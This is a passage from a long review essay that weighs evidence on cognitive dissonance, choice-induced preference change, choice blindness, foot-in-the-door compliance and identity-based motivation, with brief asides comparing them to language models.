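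The objection also leads to a rough prediction. Suppose that 70% of the high-choice students and 40% of the low-choice students felt free, and that only those who felt free changed their minds. Each high-choice student who felt free would have had to move by about 0.76 points to produce the half-point essay effect in that group. The low-choice group would then have moved by about 0.30 points on average, leaving a gap of 0.23 points, or a *d* of about 0.13. That is just above the top of the interval for attitude change (0.11). The same reasoning predicts a *d* of about 0.10 for the rating after the essay, which is also above the top of its interval (0.04).

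These percentages are guesses, but they suggest the objection is partly right, because a weak manipulation of choice should produce a much smaller effect than the reviews reported. Yet even that smaller effect wasn't visible in this study, which was probably large enough to show it.

A second criticism is based on the students' own ratings of how much choice they had, instead of the experimental groups. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that essay writers' views moved towards the position in their essays only if they reported high freedom of choice, as dissonance theory would predict. Another reanalysis found a similar correlation.

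However, the students were not randomly assigned to feel more or less free. Sleegers and colleagues point out that students who strongly oppose higher fees may both feel more coerced and be less likely to change their attitude. They also note that the relationship was reversed among the neutral writers, with those who felt freer changing less, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain. In addition, students rated their freedom after giving their attitude, so those who had just expressed a milder view of the policy may have found it easier to believe that they had written willingly. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups deserves more weight because it avoids all of these problems.

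### Masks, filler tasks and a shaky original

The Harmon-Joneses also suggested several ways the procedure might have suppressed dissonance. Most laboratories ran the study during the Covid pandemic, so students may have blamed their discomfort on masks and distancing. The unrelated task at the start may have made the essay seem less important, and the essays may have been too long.

Sleegers and colleagues reply that students were used to pandemic precautions by then, and that five minutes of writing is not long. They argue that if a short filler task can remove dissonance, people would rarely experience dissonance in ordinary life, because they are nearly always busy with something. They also doubt that anyone would have mentioned the pandemic if the replication had succeeded.

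Two of their other replies are weaker. They say the filler task should have affected both choice groups equally, but a task that removed dissonance from both groups would also remove the difference between them. They also say that if students had blamed their discomfort on Covid, the essay effect should have disappeared too, but that follows only if dissonance caused the essay effect, which is disputed.

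In 2026 the Harmon-Joneses added another criticism. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post they wrote together, asks why anyone would choose to repeat Croyle and Cooper's work when only one of the two studies in that 1983 paper had found the predicted change in attitudes. It's a fair question about the choice of study, but it is also awkward for the theory's defenders, because later researchers had treated the experiment as a typical success. (The post also argues that GPT-4o's apparent dissonance, reported in *Kernels of Selfhood*, is evidence that people have it, since the model learned from human text. But that text would have included a great many descriptions of the published experiments.)

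The earlier experiments generally look unreliable. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies that had used the essay and varied how much choice participants had, which averaged about 17 people per group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.43, which is typical of social psychology, a simple two-group experiment needs 86 people per group. The largest of the earlier studies had 70. None had its analyses registered in advance. Studies that small would often miss a real effect, so the mostly successful published results suggest that many failures went unpublished.

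Sleegers and colleagues tested only one of several procedures and don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory. But anyone who wants to use the effect of choice as evidence about human values now needs a large experiment in which the effect reliably appears.

There could still be an effect in some places even if the average is close to zero. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* proposes reanalysing the replication data from 18 countries. It predicts stronger effects in more individualistic countries and among people who see themselves as more independent of others, but it does not yet report results. Vaidis and colleagues found no statistically significant variation between laboratories, which makes large cultural differences less likely but doesn't rule out small ones.

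### Persuasion by one's own arguments

Only the essay effect replicated, and it has at least three possible explanations. The inconsistency between opinion and essay may have been enough to cause dissonance, whether or not students felt they had a choice. Students may have inferred a milder opinion from what they had written, as Bem's self-perception theory suggests. Or they may have thought of some good reasons to raise fees.

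Bem's self-perception theory does not easily explain the result, because it predicts less change when students write on instruction. Vaidis and colleagues add that both groups who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the neutral group, which self-perception alone would not explain. The difference in discomfort was small (*d* = 0.22 for the high-choice writers), and the difference in conflict was larger (*d* = 0.58).

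Although that is consistent with dissonance, discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change in attitudes. Among high-choice writers, those who reported more discomfort were *less* favourable to the policy afterwards. If discomfort had caused the change, adjusting for it statistically should have shrunk the difference between the essay and neutral groups. Instead, the difference grew from 0.46 points to 0.51, and to 0.63 after adjusting for conflict.

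This isn't conclusive either. Students rated their feelings after giving their attitudes, so a student whose discomfort had already led her to soften her view might have remembered less discomfort. Committed opponents of the policy may also have hated writing the essay but kept their views, which could hide a real effect of discomfort in the other students.

Self-persuasion fits the main results with the fewest additional assumptions. Students in both choice groups had to come up with arguments for the same policy, so their views should have shifted by about the same amount, and they did. The neutral group had no reason to think of such arguments. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this explanation.

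The 1959 experiment is at most weak evidence against it. The $20 students argued at least as well as the $1 students, yet ended up only 0.40 points more favourable than the control group, probably about a fifth of a standard deviation. But that difference is not far below the essay effect in the replication, and groups of 20 are much too small to distinguish it from zero.

A better test would include students who read someone else's arguments for higher fees and write nothing. If their views shifted as much as the writers' did, coming up with the arguments oneself would have no extra effect. Festinger and Carlsmith describe two experiments from the 1950s by Janis and King that came close to this. People who improvised a speech against their own view changed more than people who heard the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought this was because the improvisers had to think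 up new arguments.

The distinction matters for the claim that past acts make a person's values more stable. If self-persuasion is responsible, the person is influenced by the reasons she has found, and this could continue even if she forgot the essay. She might also drop the new opinion as soon as she heard better reasons against it, because having written the essay would not pressure her to keep it.

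### A rating taken minutes later

Students in the replication reported their attitudes right after submitting their essays, and no one asked them again later. An experiment like this can show that an act affects what people say next, but not that the effect lasts or would change how a student votes in a referendum on fees. It also can't show whether the change depends on remembering the essay, because everyone could still remember it. Some researchers think people need time to work through dissonance, so asking immediately might miss part of the effect, but most earlier studies had no delay either.

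The procedure is also less relevant because it tests whether acting against a value weakens it, while the argument about stable values depends on whether acting in line with a value strengthens it. Croyle and Cooper's experiment included students who argued for their own side. Vaidis and colleagues replaced that group with the neutral one, partly because writing in support of an opinion may strengthen it, which is the effect that the argument about stable values relies on.

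### The flying-saucer group

Festinger's most famous example of people holding on to a position covered weeks rather than minutes. *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book he wrote with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. According to the book, when neither arrived, the committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided.

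*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) disputes almost all of this, using research notes from Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. The university unsealed the papers in early 2025, according to an article on the history website Bunk. The notes show that members were already recruiting before the predicted date of the flood. One describes members working hard to convince five visiting teenagers that they were among the 144,000 people to be saved. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had also published her prophecy in a magazine that September, although *When Prophecy Fails* says that no one who received his announcement seemed to have printed it.

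The researchers also interfered. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything for the cause and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote a new message, according to which the flood was off because the group had spread so much light. This episode became the book's central example of a belief surviving after it was disproved.

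The group broke up soon afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected to be picked up physically, and her many later writings don't defend the prophecy. Kelly concludes that the book misrepresents the case, and that this was deliberate.

In reply, the QOSHE post says that the original theory never predicted that beliefs would always intensify after a failure or stay that way forever. That is true, and Kelly accepts that members kept up their belief for several days. Martin's later remark could even be another way of reducing dissonance, since she revised what she had expected instead of admitting she was wrong. But the book also claimed a marked increase in recruiting, which the notes contradict.

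Laughead's speech is still a striking example of someone treating his past sacrifices as a reason to go on believing. However, he made it to Riecken, a researcher who was pretending to need reassurance, so nobody can know what he would have said or believed if Riecken had not been there.

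## Experiments on how choosing changes liking

People choose between similar things every day, much more often than they write essays against their own views. Choosing is also more relevant to the argument about stable values, because acting on a slight preference may strengthen it. The psychologist Jack Brehm published the first free-choice experiment in 1956. His participants rated household goods, chose between two of them, and then rated the goods again. On average, they rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower.

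Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and measure it as the change in the chosen item's rating minus the change in the rejected item's rating. Suppose someone chooses a toaster over a lamp, and her rating of the toaster then rises from 6 to 6.5 while her rating of the lamp falls from 6 to 5. The spread is 0.5 − (−1), or 1.5 points. Festinger would say the lamp's good points and the toaster's bad points clash with her choice, so she revises her opinion of both. Bem would say she learns from her choice which one she prefers.

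Dozens of later experiments found the same pattern with items such as posters, foods and jobs. But in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that the ratings would spread apart even if choosing had no effect on what people like.

### Two items rated 7

A rating is only a rough measure of how much someone likes something. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a lamp both 7 out of 10, but if she rated them many times, the toaster would average 7.6 and the lamp 6.4. When she has to choose, she takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, the best guess for each rating is its average. The toaster would then gain 0.6 and the lamp would lose 0.6, giving a spread of 1.2 although her preferences haven't changed.

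The experimenter uses her choice to sort the items into "chosen" and "rejected", but her choice depends on the difference that the first ratings missed. If she had picked the lamp by mistake, the spread would have been −1.2, but people usually pick what they like. If she takes the toaster 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1.2, or 0.72. The average is zero only if she is equally likely to take either one.

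An easy choice, such as one between items rated 9 and 3, adds almost no information to the ratings and so produces little false spread. This weakens the case of dissonance researchers, who had long treated the larger spread after difficult choices as a sign of dissonance. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments, each with ten artificial participants whose preferences for 80 items never changed. Difficult choices produced a clear spread and easy ones hardly any. When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, most came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Dissonance theory predicts all of these results, because a person would need to justify giving up something good or accepting something bad.

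The same problem can affect experiments that use a second choice in place of a second rating. Chen and Risen discuss one in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, as if rejecting it had made them like it less. But suppose a child picks sticker A over sticker B, and the third sticker is C. Her order of preference is then probably ABC, ACB or CAB, and in two of these three she already prefers C to B. She should take B about 33% of the time even if her preferences don't change.

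Chen and Risen also claimed to prove mathematically that stable preferences always produce a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that this is wrong in general, though it holds when the first ratings are identical. If the first ratings are two points apart, chance has probably exaggerated the gap. For example, if the true values are 7.5 and 6.5 but the first ratings are 8 and 6, the second ratings will tend to move closer together, giving a spread of −1 if the person chose the better item. Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the older findings remain informative because the bias could go either way. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they also note that dissonance experiments typically use closely rated pairs, and those were the pairs that produced a false positive spread in their own simulations.

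### Moving the choice to the end

Chen and Risen's solution was to have some people rate everything twice before choosing. These participants' choices still show which item they preferred, but can't have affected ratings they had already given. Any spread in this group must come from the artifact, so subtracting it from the spread in the usual group, who chose between the two ratings, gives an estimate of the effect of choosing.

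In the first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 postcard-sized art prints twice, and each chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and half made it after the second. Each student made 12 choices and knew they would receive only one of the posters they picked, so this choice may not have mattered much to them. In the second experiment, 100 students made the choice knowing they would get the print they chose.

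| Experiment | Spread when students chose between the rankings | Spread when students chose after both rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (80 students) | 2.20 places | 1.75 places | 0.45 |
| Second (100 students) | 1.94 places | 0.94 places | 1.00 |

The artifact accounts for about four-fifths of the spread in the first experiment and about half in the second. Chance could easily explain the remaining difference in the first experiment, while the remaining difference in the second was borderline significant (*p* = 0.06, *d* ≈ 0.4).

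An older method of analysis would have made the first experiment look like a success. Many researchers had dropped choosers who went against their own first ranking, then compared the rest with people who ranked the items twice and never chose. Chen and Risen used this method on their data and found a statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.046). The method removes people with doubtful preferences only from the group that chose.

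Subtracting the artifact works only if the late choices are as informative about people's preferences as the early ones. That assumption seems reasonable here, since 70% of early choosers and 72% of late choosers picked the print they had first ranked higher.

### The effect that remains

Izuma and Murayama combined four results from experiments that properly controlled for the artifact, including Chen and Risen's two. The average effect was *d* = 0.26 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of 18 studies. One of the four results came from a brain-imaging experiment by Izuma's group, in which activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, changed much as the ratings did.

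In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 artifact-free studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that unpublished failures explain the result.

That is probably the best single estimate, but the true effect could well be smaller than 0.40. These studies averaged only about 51 people each, and statistical checks for missing studies can overlook many of them. Reviews of the essay experiments also reported substantial effects before 39 laboratories failed to find any effect of choice. Still, researchers designed these experiments to remove a specific error, and an effect remained.

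In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) report a large preregistered experiment that found no effect, though it tested a narrower idea. A journal reviewed their plan before they collected any data. Online participants in Britain first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse. For example, the target might pay £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise, while the alternative offered the same prizes with the odds shifted by five percentage points. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant either the better or the worse lotteries as targets, so they could control what people chose without deceiving them. Participants then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse.

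Alós-Ferrer and Granic excluded people who had picked an obviously worse lottery at least once, which left 586 people in the analysis. People who had earlier chosen the targets picked them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 times for people who had earlier rejected them.

This is good evidence that picking something doesn't automatically make it more attractive, at least when money is at stake and the options are clearly described. It is much weaker evidence against Festinger's or Bem's theory, because people who take the obviously better lottery have no sacrifice to justify and learn nothing about their tastes except that they prefer more money. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that choices involving a real trade-off are a separate question.

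### Choices without a preference behind them

Experimenters can also avoid the artifact by deciding at random which item a person will believe she chose. In the toaster example, she would then "choose" the toaster half the time and the lamp half the time, and the false spreads of 1.2 and −1.2 would cancel. Any remaining spread must come from the belief that she had chosen, because her earlier preference did not affect which item she was led to believe she chose.

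Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, did this with 21 people and 80 holiday destinations. They told participants that two destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the one they preferred. In fact, only strings of symbols appeared, for two thousandths of a second. After participants pressed the left or right button, two destinations appeared, with a star above the one they had supposedly chosen. Participants later rated the starred destinations higher than before, while their ratings of the "rejected" ones didn't change.

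In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, participants watched a computer choose and pressed a button to show which destination it had picked. Their ratings did not change, so seeing a star next to a destination isn't enough to change how people rate it. They apparently have to think they made the choice themselves. However, Izuma and Murayama point out that the blind-choice effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction.

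*I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) reports four similar experiments with computer-generated faces, each with about 20 people. Ratings of the "chosen" faces rose when participants thought they were picking the face they preferred, but not when they thought they were picking the rounder one. This fits both Festinger's and Bem's theories, since judging a face to be rounder is little evidence of liking it.

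Another of the four results is harder to explain. When participants thought they were picking the face they liked *less*, their ratings didn't change, though both theories predict a fall for that face. Nakamura and Kawabata suggest that selecting a face for any reason might make it slightly more attractive, which could have cancelled out the fall. If so, the rounder faces should have benefited too, but they didn't.

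In the last experiment, before participants rated the faces again, the researchers told them that the two flashed faces had been identical and unrelated to the faces shown afterwards. Everyone signed a form about this. Ratings of the "chosen" faces still rose. If participants believed the explanation, they were not simply trying to look consistent, and they no longer had a reason to treat the choice as a clue to their taste. They may have changed their opinion when they chose and kept the new opinion after losing the reason for it. Every participant received the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether it weakened the effect.

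Inserted answers put language models in a similar position, and researchers call any extra confidence in such an answer choice-supportive bias.

Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment that achieved much the same control with real choices and no deception. It took two items a person had rated equally and paired one with something she liked more and the other with something she liked less, so that she would probably reject the first and choose the second. The relevant analysis treated every pair as if she had done so, even when she hadn't, so her actual choices played no part in sorting the items. Her ratings of the two items still moved apart.

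### Swapped faces and altered opinions

In a blind choice, the person has no real choice to remember. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced a different trick in 2005. A participant is shown photographs of two faces and points to the one she finds more attractive. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give her the other photograph and asks why she chose it. People often fail to notice the switch and give reasons for choosing the face they rejected. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

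This method severely tests whether choosing changes liking, because the artifact now works against the predicted result. Suppose the woman in the earlier example picks the toaster, and the experimenter convinces her that she picked the lamp. If her preferences are stable, her next ratings should still drift towards 7.6 for the toaster and 6.4 for the lamp, a spread of −1.2 for the choice she thinks she made. If the lamp gains on the toaster instead, her earlier preference is a poor explanation for the change. Izuma and Murayama count later work by Johansson's group among the studies that support a real effect of choice.

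Some people notice the swap. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which repeated the experiment on a computer in Singapore, found that people's certainty about their choices helped predict whether they would notice later swaps. Those who are fooled may therefore include some who never really preferred the face they pointed to, which would partly bring back the original problem. The results are also better evidence about weak preferences than about strong ones.

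In experiments published in 2018, Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and others used the same trick on political opinions, which are much closer to people's values than holiday destinations or strangers' faces are. Participants filled in a survey on political issues, and the researchers secretly moved some of their answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. Their opinions shifted towards the altered answers, and some of the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also explained the opinion they supposedly held.

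That last result is a reason to be careful about what "choosing" means here. People can persuade themselves by explaining an opinion, as the essay writers in the 39-laboratory replication may have done. People who only confirmed the false answer shifted too, so it may have had some influence of its own, but much of the lasting change seems to have come from the reasons others gave for it.

### Weeks and years

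Choosing can help stabilise someone's values only if the resulting preferences last much longer than a week. The longest follow-up is *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* by Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*, 39 undergraduates rated 80 holiday destinations, made hypothetical choices between some of them, and rated them again immediately afterwards and two and a half to three years later. The changes in their ratings were still present in the final round.

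Lasting change is weak evidence by itself, though. A woman who preferred the toaster all along will probably still prefer it in three years, so the artifact can last as long as a real effect would. The researchers included a control for this, in which people chose after the ratings, but those people chose about three years after the first session, while the main choices took place on the first day.

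Izuma and Murayama object that one set of choices may have been noisier than the other. In the toaster example, choices that match the person's true preference 80% of the time produce a false spread of 0.72. If three years of forgetting and changing tastes reduced the match to 60%, the false spread would be only 0.24, and subtracting it from 0.72 would leave an apparent lasting effect of 0.48 where there was none. The control could also remove too much, because people who choose on the same day as their last rating may choose in line with their mood that day.

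Izuma and Murayama add that the paper reported a significant difference between the main choices and the control immediately after choosing, but did not report one for the ratings three years later. So the study is fair evidence of a short-term effect, but the three-year claim remains unsettled.

Older findings on how long the spread lasts are mixed, even within the first 90 minutes. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an experiment with books in which the spread held steady for 30 minutes. In another, with jobs, ratings did not change at first. After four minutes people showed signs of regret and rated the rejected job higher. The usual spread appeared after 15 minutes and was gone after 90. Neither experiment controlled for the artifact.

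The Singapore experiment is more useful here because, in swapped trials, the artifact and the effect push ratings in opposite directions. When participants rated the faces again two weeks later, the researchers found no difference between faces from swapped and ordinary trials. The changed political opinions had lasted at least a week, but political issues gave those participants more to think about than a stranger's face would, and many of them had argued for their new position.

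Memory may also matter. In *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* (Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett, 2018), people who misremembered which of two paintings they had chosen were generally more likely to choose the other one the second time. This could also be because people with no real preference forget their choice and switch more easily.

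## Small commitments, identity and later behaviour

Changes in how people rate posters or holiday destinations matter to the argument about human values only if people also act differently afterwards. Foot-in-the-door experiments measure behaviour more directly. A researcher asks people for a small favour, then someone asks them for a much larger one, often days later. The foot-in-the-door effect is how much more willing people are to grant the large request because they granted the small one.

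### A small sign and a large one

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first two of these experiments in 1966. Both took place in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a caller phoned women at home, said he worked for a consumers' group, and asked eight questions about household soaps. Three days later he phoned again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards and listing every product. Of the 36 women who had received the soap questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of another 36 who received only the large request.

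The experiment had two more groups of 36 women. In one, the caller asked the women whether they would answer the soap questions but never put the questions to them, and 33.3% later agreed to the visit. In the other, the women had only heard about the organisation, and 27.8% agreed. Answering the questions seems to have mattered more than agreeing to answer them or knowing the caller.

In the second experiment, researchers went door to door and asked people to sign a petition or display a small sign. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn.

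| Small request two weeks earlier | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |

The people in the last row had signed something on another subject, for someone else, and were still almost three times as likely to accept the sign as people who had not been asked for anything. Freedman and Fraser suggested that they had come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. The difference between the two groups is about 31 percentage points, but each group had only 19 to 25 people, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 4 to 58.

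### A much smaller effect in later studies

Freedman and Fraser's results convert to correlations of about 0.32 for the soap questions and 0.59 for the two matching signs, where 0 means that the first request made no difference. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 review by James Dillard and colleagues, reports an average of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If about half of all the people asked say yes, a correlation of 0.17 means a difference of 17 percentage points between those who had the small request and those who did not. A review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, with nearly half of the studies finding no effect or the opposite one.

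Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works only when the request is for a good cause, and that it works better when people are not paid for the first favour. The delay between the two requests made no difference. Jerry Burger's 1999 review adds that the effect is larger when people carry out the first request and when someone tells them how helpful they are. The effect can reverse when the same person makes the second request immediately after the first, perhaps because people feel they have already done their share.

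More recently, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 37 results from foot-in-the-door experiments with charitable or helpful requests. The average effect was 0.44 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's *d*, a fairly typical size for social psychology. But the studies averaged only 90 people each, and one of two statistical checks suggested that unsuccessful studies were missing.

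Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. They report in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that it worked only in Ukraine in 2003 and in neither country in 2013. They also report that people had become less willing to comply in general, and that no one has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

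The effect therefore looks real on average but modest, and it depends on where, when and how someone asks. A person who signs a petition may be somewhat more likely to help with the campaign later, but most signers probably won't agree to put a large sign on their lawn.

### Whether people come to see themselves as helpful

Freedman and Fraser's explanation is close to Bem's self-perception theory, and some of the evidence fits it well. Paying people to agree to the first request weakens the effect, as both Bem and Festinger would predict. What people infer about themselves also doesn't depend on who is asking, which would explain why the effect can still occur when someone else makes the second request.

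If helping makes people see themselves as helpful, refusing should make them see themselves as unhelpful. Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham tested this in *To comply or not comply* (1975). They asked 30 people to answer 8 survey questions, which almost anyone would do, and 32 others to answer 50, which almost nobody would. A second organisation then asked both groups, along with people who had received no earlier request, to answer 30 questions. As the theory predicts, those first asked to answer 8 questions were more likely to agree than people with no earlier request, and those first asked to answer 50 were less likely.

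Refusing a request can also make people more likely to agree to the next one. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, the requester asks for something enormous, accepts the refusal and immediately asks for something smaller. Dillard and colleagues found that this increases compliance by about as much as the foot-in-the-door technique, but only when the second request follows quickly. The person presumably feels guilty or wants to return the concession. So a refusal may change how people see themselves, but other pressures can outweigh that change.

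Burger and Guadagno's results are harder for Bem's theory to explain. In the first of three studies in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (2003), some students signed a letter asking the president to support aid for homeless people. A few days later, a caller asked them to help with a food drive. Signing the letter made students with a clear view of themselves more likely to help. Bem's theory applies when internal cues are weak, so one might have expected the effect among students who were unsure what they were like. One possible reply is that both kinds of student conclude from signing that they are helpful people, but only those with a clear self-concept continue to see themselves that way.

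In 1990, Dillard directly tested whether changes in how people saw themselves accounted for the effect, varying the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or merely agreed to it. He concludes in *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* that people may well be inferring something about themselves, but not quite in the way that strict self-perception theory requires. In *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, Gamian-Wilk defends changes in self-image as a cause, but argues that there may be two separate foot-in-the-door techniques with different mechanisms. Burger thinks that several processes operate at once, some in opposite directions. That would explain the uneven results, though a theory with enough processes can explain almost any result.

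### Identities that the situation brings to mind

The psychologist Daphna Oyserman's theory of identity-based motivation starts from a person's current situation rather than a past act. Everyone has many identities, such as parent, cyclist or shop owner, and the situation determines which one comes to mind. People then prefer to act in ways that fit that identity. Suppose the resident owns a shop on the main road and has a child at the school on the same road. She might oppose the bypass at a traders' meeting because it would take away customers, but support it at the school gate because it would reduce lorry traffic.

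The active identity also affects how people interpret difficulty. If an action fits who they are, they tend to take difficulty as a sign that the action is important, and keep trying. If it doesn't fit, they take difficulty as a sign that the action is impossible for people like them, and give up. Oyserman argues that this is one reason children who want to go to college may still stop doing their homework.

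Oyserman, Deborah Bybee and Kathy Terry tested a school programme based on these ideas in a trial published in 2006. They randomly assigned 264 low-income eighth-graders, 141 to the programme and 123 to their ordinary classes. In 11 sessions early in the school year, the programme's students described the adults they hoped to become, drew timelines with obstacles and decision points, and worked out what they would need to do at school to reach their goals. The sessions presented difficulty as a normal part of working towards those goals. Over two years of follow-up, these students got better grades and test scores, missed fewer days, misbehaved less in class and had fewer symptoms of depression than the control group.

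Random assignment and a two-year follow-up make this much stronger evidence than most of the experiments above. But the students also practised planning and solving problems, which might have helped even if their identities hadn't changed. The team found that changes in how students imagined their future selves statistically accounted for part of the benefit. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers could randomly assign the programme but not the changes in self-image. In later versions, ordinary teachers ran the sessions. Oyserman's group reported better results in classrooms where teachers followed the programme closely, though those teachers may have been better at teaching anyway.

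### Acting in character without recalling an act

This theory weakens the claim that past acts keep people's values stable only if they remember those acts. Someone has to know that she is a parent, but she doesn't need to recall any particular thing she did as one. The identity can even be one she expects to have in the future. In a 2010 experiment, Mesmin Destin and Oyserman showed some children how much adults' earnings depend on education, and showed others the high earnings of entertainers and athletes. The first group was about eight times as likely as the second to hand in optional homework, though nobody had reminded them of any homework they had done before.

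Ferguson and colleagues' review offers a rough test of whether remembering a past act is enough to produce consistency. In 45 comparisons, experimenters asked people to recall something good they had done, then compared their later behaviour with that of control groups. The average effect was almost exactly zero, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.11. The comparisons mix many kinds of later behaviour, so opposite effects may have cancelled out, and people in the control groups also had memories of their own good deeds. Even so, deliberately recalling a good act doesn't seem to change later behaviour much by itself.

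Foot-in-the-door experiments can't settle whether the effect depends on people remembering their earlier commitment, because researchers rarely checked whether they did. Delay makes no difference to the effect, as it might if the effect depended on a fading memory, but people could probably still remember a stranger's visit from two weeks earlier.

If identities influence behaviour more than remembered acts do, much of the apparent stability of human values may come from stable surroundings. For example, visiting the school gate every morning reminds a resident of the same identity each time. A language model's standing instructions, which usually return after a reset, could have a similar effect.

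### "Voting" and "being a voter"

In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that a small change in wording, which presented voting as an identity, increased turnout. Just before an election, people answered ten survey questions that referred either to "voting" or to "being a voter". The researchers expected the noun to make people see voting as a way to become a certain kind of person. Official records showed that 95.5% of the "voter" group in California voted in the 2008 presidential election, compared with 81.8% of the "voting" group. In New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%.

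The two experiments had only 88 and 214 participants. If the two groups in California were equal in size, the percentages correspond to 42 and 36 voters out of 44, a difference of six people. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, note that a piece of non-partisan mail typically raises turnout by about half a percentage point, and the most effective kind of phone call by about three points.

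A replication asked 4,468 registered voters in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee ten questions by phone before the 2014 primaries, worded with either "voter" or "voting". Turnout was 30.1% in the "voter" group and 31.1% in the "voting" group, and the 95% interval for the effect of the noun ran from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. A much shorter, ordinary reminder to vote worked better than either survey. The "voter" group did express more positive views of voting on 7 of the 10 questions.

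Bryan replied that the identity has to be one that people want. Few people care about being a voter in an uncontested August primary, and fewer than 10% of the primaries in the study were competitive enough to attract much attention. The objection is reasonable and fits identity-based motivation, in which the situation affects what an identity means. Gerber's team responded with a second experiment during three elections for governor and one for mayor of Houston, and again reported no effect.

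Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, then reanalysed the second experiment. That experiment had surveyed people over four days, including all of election day, and had not excluded those who had already voted. The original experiments had surveyed people only on the day before the election or before 9 a.m. on election day. When Bryan and colleagues kept only the people surveyed the day before the election, many of the most obvious analyses showed that the noun had increased turnout.

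They based their choice of day on the original design, but they made it when the data were already available, and they used one-tailed tests, which make a positive result easier to obtain. Even if they are right, an effect that appears only when people hear the wording the day before is too brief to tell us much about values that last for years.

Gerber et al. (2020) ran a third, preregistered experiment during the 2016 presidential election, which largely removes the objection about dull elections. The noun had no detectable effect, even in competitive states. Some wording may still change turnout in some elections, but there is now little reason to expect a difference of 11 or 14 points. The school programme's results don't depend on this, because changing how students think about their future over 11 sessions is quite different from changing a verb to a noun.

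### When a good act is followed by a worse one

A person who signs a petition might also feel that she has done enough. Moral licensing occurs when a good act makes people behave worse afterwards, as if they had earned permission. In the best-known experiments, which Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001, some participants first had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. They were then more likely than other participants to say that an imaginary job would suit a white person or a man better.

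One of the two main explanations is that the good act may raise people's opinion of themselves enough that they can lapse and still think well of themselves. The other is that it may change how they see the later act. Someone who has just rejected sexism, for example, can more easily believe that she favours a man for good reasons.

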